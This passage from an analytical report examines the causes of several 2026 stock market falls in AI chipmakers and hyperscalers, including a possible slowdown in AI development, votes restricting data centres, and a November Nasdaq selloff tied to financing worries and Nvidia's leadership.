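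Cheaper chips could also explain the gains. If some customers stopped ordering, Nvidia might have to cut its prices, and the hyperscalers would pay less for the chips they still bought. That would move profit from chipmakers to their customers even if every data centre was worth building.

Dan Ives, the analyst who had defended Nvidia in 2024 and 2025, suggested another reason, which was that Meta and other developers could catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. This fits Meta's gain better than Microsoft's, since Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI.

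The size of Alphabet's gain is a further reason for doubt. The company was worth about $4 trillion that autumn, so a rise of almost 2% added roughly $75 billion. If investors saw a 20% chance that Alphabet would cancel a full year's spending of $200 billion, and believed the spending would have earned nothing, the expected saving would be only $40 billion. Avoiding wasteful capex could explain the whole gain only if investors expected several years of cuts or thought a slowdown very likely.

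Luria himself did not think a slowdown was likely. He argued that the developers were not slowing down until they announced a halt to training, which they had not done. Amazon's fall also fits the theory poorly, because Amazon had the largest spending plan of the four and would have saved the most by cutting it. Investors may have worried more about lost cloud business, since Amazon rents computing power to AI developers, including Anthropic.

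These moves came on a morning of other bad news. Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. None of this explains why investors would sell chipmakers and buy Alphabet, but it may have made the chipmakers' losses larger. The hyperscalers gained only 1% to 2%, which could happen on an ordinary day.

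A cleaner test would be for one hyperscaler to choose to cut its spending plans while its rivals kept building. If its shares rose, investors probably thought the last dollars it had planned to spend were a poor use of money. Microsoft's gain in October, after it spent less than analysts expected, came close to this test, but it had spent less because its suppliers were late, not by choice.

In September investors had no reason to think that AI was nearing a limit. Amodei wanted to slow down because models were becoming dangerously capable. An investor could have sold Nvidia that morning while expecting the next tenfold increase in computing power to make models much better, because developers might agree not to use it or governments might forbid them to.

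### November: votes against data centres

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the US elections on 3 November, and voters also backed candidates and local measures that would restrict new data centres. In July, New York had become the first state to halt construction of large data centres, with a one-year moratorium. Empirical Research estimated at the time that about 70% of planned projects faced some opposition.

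Shares rose on the day after the vote and fell sharply on Thursday 5 November. Oreskovic (2026), *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, reported that the Nasdaq was down 5.2% in midday trading, a loss of more than $3 trillion, and that the chip index was heading for its worst day since March 2020. AMD and Micron were down about 14% and Nvidia 8%. CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to build data centres and rent them out, was down 9% and on course to lose 18% in two days.

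Investors knew the main results on Wednesday, so the delay calls for some caution about the cause. But new information also arrived. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, told a conference that day that building in the United States was "going to be harder" and that every hyperscaler was considering sites abroad. On Thursday Ives, by then at Yorkville Ives, moved his forecast for the peak in capex growth from 2028 or 2029 to 2027. He expected at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 planned AI data centres to be cancelled and up to 20% to face long regulatory delays.

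Ives still expected the big technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. His forecast depended on how quickly they could get permission to build, not on how good the next generation of models would be.

Meta fell 3.4% that day and Microsoft 2.8%, although investors had bought both in September on the prospect of less building. If the extra data centres were a waste of money, a law against building them should have been good news for the companies' owners. Investors may have reacted differently because local rules block projects by location, including profitable ones, while a company that chooses to slow down can drop its worst projects first. The whole market was also falling, and both stocks fell less than the Nasdaq, so the general selling may have hidden some benefit that investors saw in lower spending.

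A shortage of new data centres should also make existing ones more valuable, because customers would compete for the space. CoreWeave's fall suggests that investors cared much less about this than about the company's debts and its need to grow.

### The Nasdaq's worst week since 2020

Two weeks later the Nasdaq fell 10% in a week, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value. Croucher interprets this as investors judging how companies pay for AI, rather than the technology itself. Nvidia had just reported that its revenue had more than doubled, so the selling did not follow bad news about chip demand. Ten-year bond yields were near 5%, the Federal Reserve was still raising rates, and most hyperscalers were spending more cash than they earned.

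High interest rates make this explanation plausible but can't by themselves explain the timing, because yields had already touched 5% in September. Share prices fall when the discount rate rises, and it would have to rise a lot to explain the selloff. If investors expect a company's profits to grow 6% a year forever and use a discount rate of 10%, the rate must rise to about 10.4% to lower the company's value by 10%. If government bond yields rose by less than 0.4 percentage points during the week, investors must have demanded more compensation for risk, expected lower profits or sold for some other reason.

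Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, in the largest public offering ever. Croucher thinks this tested the prices investors were willing to pay for AI companies. Some investors may also have sold other technology shares to buy Anthropic's. The company was worth $1.18 trillion the next day and presumably sold only a small stake, so buyers needed to raise far less than $4 trillion. Market value can fall by more than the amount sold when everyone is trying to sell at once, but the offering is unlikely to be the main cause of the selloff.

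Nvidia's own crisis was larger. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive that month over a personal scandal, which brought closer scrutiny from lawmakers and regulators, and Nvidia's shares fell 23% in the week. If the company was worth about $3.3 trillion at the end of that week, as it was in early December, it had lost roughly $1 trillion. That is about a quarter of the total loss and leaves some $3 trillion to explain.

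The board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November. Nvidia's shares jumped and US stock futures rebounded, so investors had apparently seen his departure as a risk to other companies as well as Nvidia. Nvidia invests in its customers and guarantees some of their debts, and a weaker Nvidia might do less of both. Nvidia also said it would be "disciplined and selective" about such support in future.

If financing was the main worry, companies that borrowed heavily to build data centres should have fallen much further that week than Microsoft, which could build them with its own cash. Lenders should also have demanded higher yields on hyperscalers' bonds relative to government bonds. Croucher suggests watching those yields but gives no figures for the week. Ives blamed a "perfect storm" that included the election, Huang's exit and the Federal Reserve, and thought investors were wrong to sell.

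### Falling prices and improving models

The five falls had different main causes, and none of them repeated the cost shock that investors had seen in DeepSeek.

| Episode | Main kind of cause | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| 15–17 July | Competition for Chinese developers, high valuations for chipmakers | Gemini's delay, the war with Iran |
| Rest of July | Finance: doubts that capex could keep accelerating | Crowded holdings, a new rival in memory chips |
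| 14 September | Politics: a possible agreed or imposed slowdown, prompted by rapid gains in capability | Oil prices, interest rates |
| 5 November | Politics: limits on new data centres | Debt at companies such as CoreWeave |
| 16–20 November | Finance and Nvidia's leadership | The election, Anthropic's share sale |

These labels are judgements, and the causes overlap. For example, a law that delays a data centre also delays the revenue that would repay its lenders, so political news can become financial news within a day.

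AI models improved quickly throughout 2026, including in the months when share prices fell. Better models can even cause chip shares to fall, as in September, when the models' abilities frightened the people building them. A better model can also hurt a rival developer, as K3 hurt Zhipu. Chip shares had also risen far more than one year's improvement in models could easily explain. In mid-July, the chip index was almost 18% below its June peak but still more than twice as high as a year earlier.
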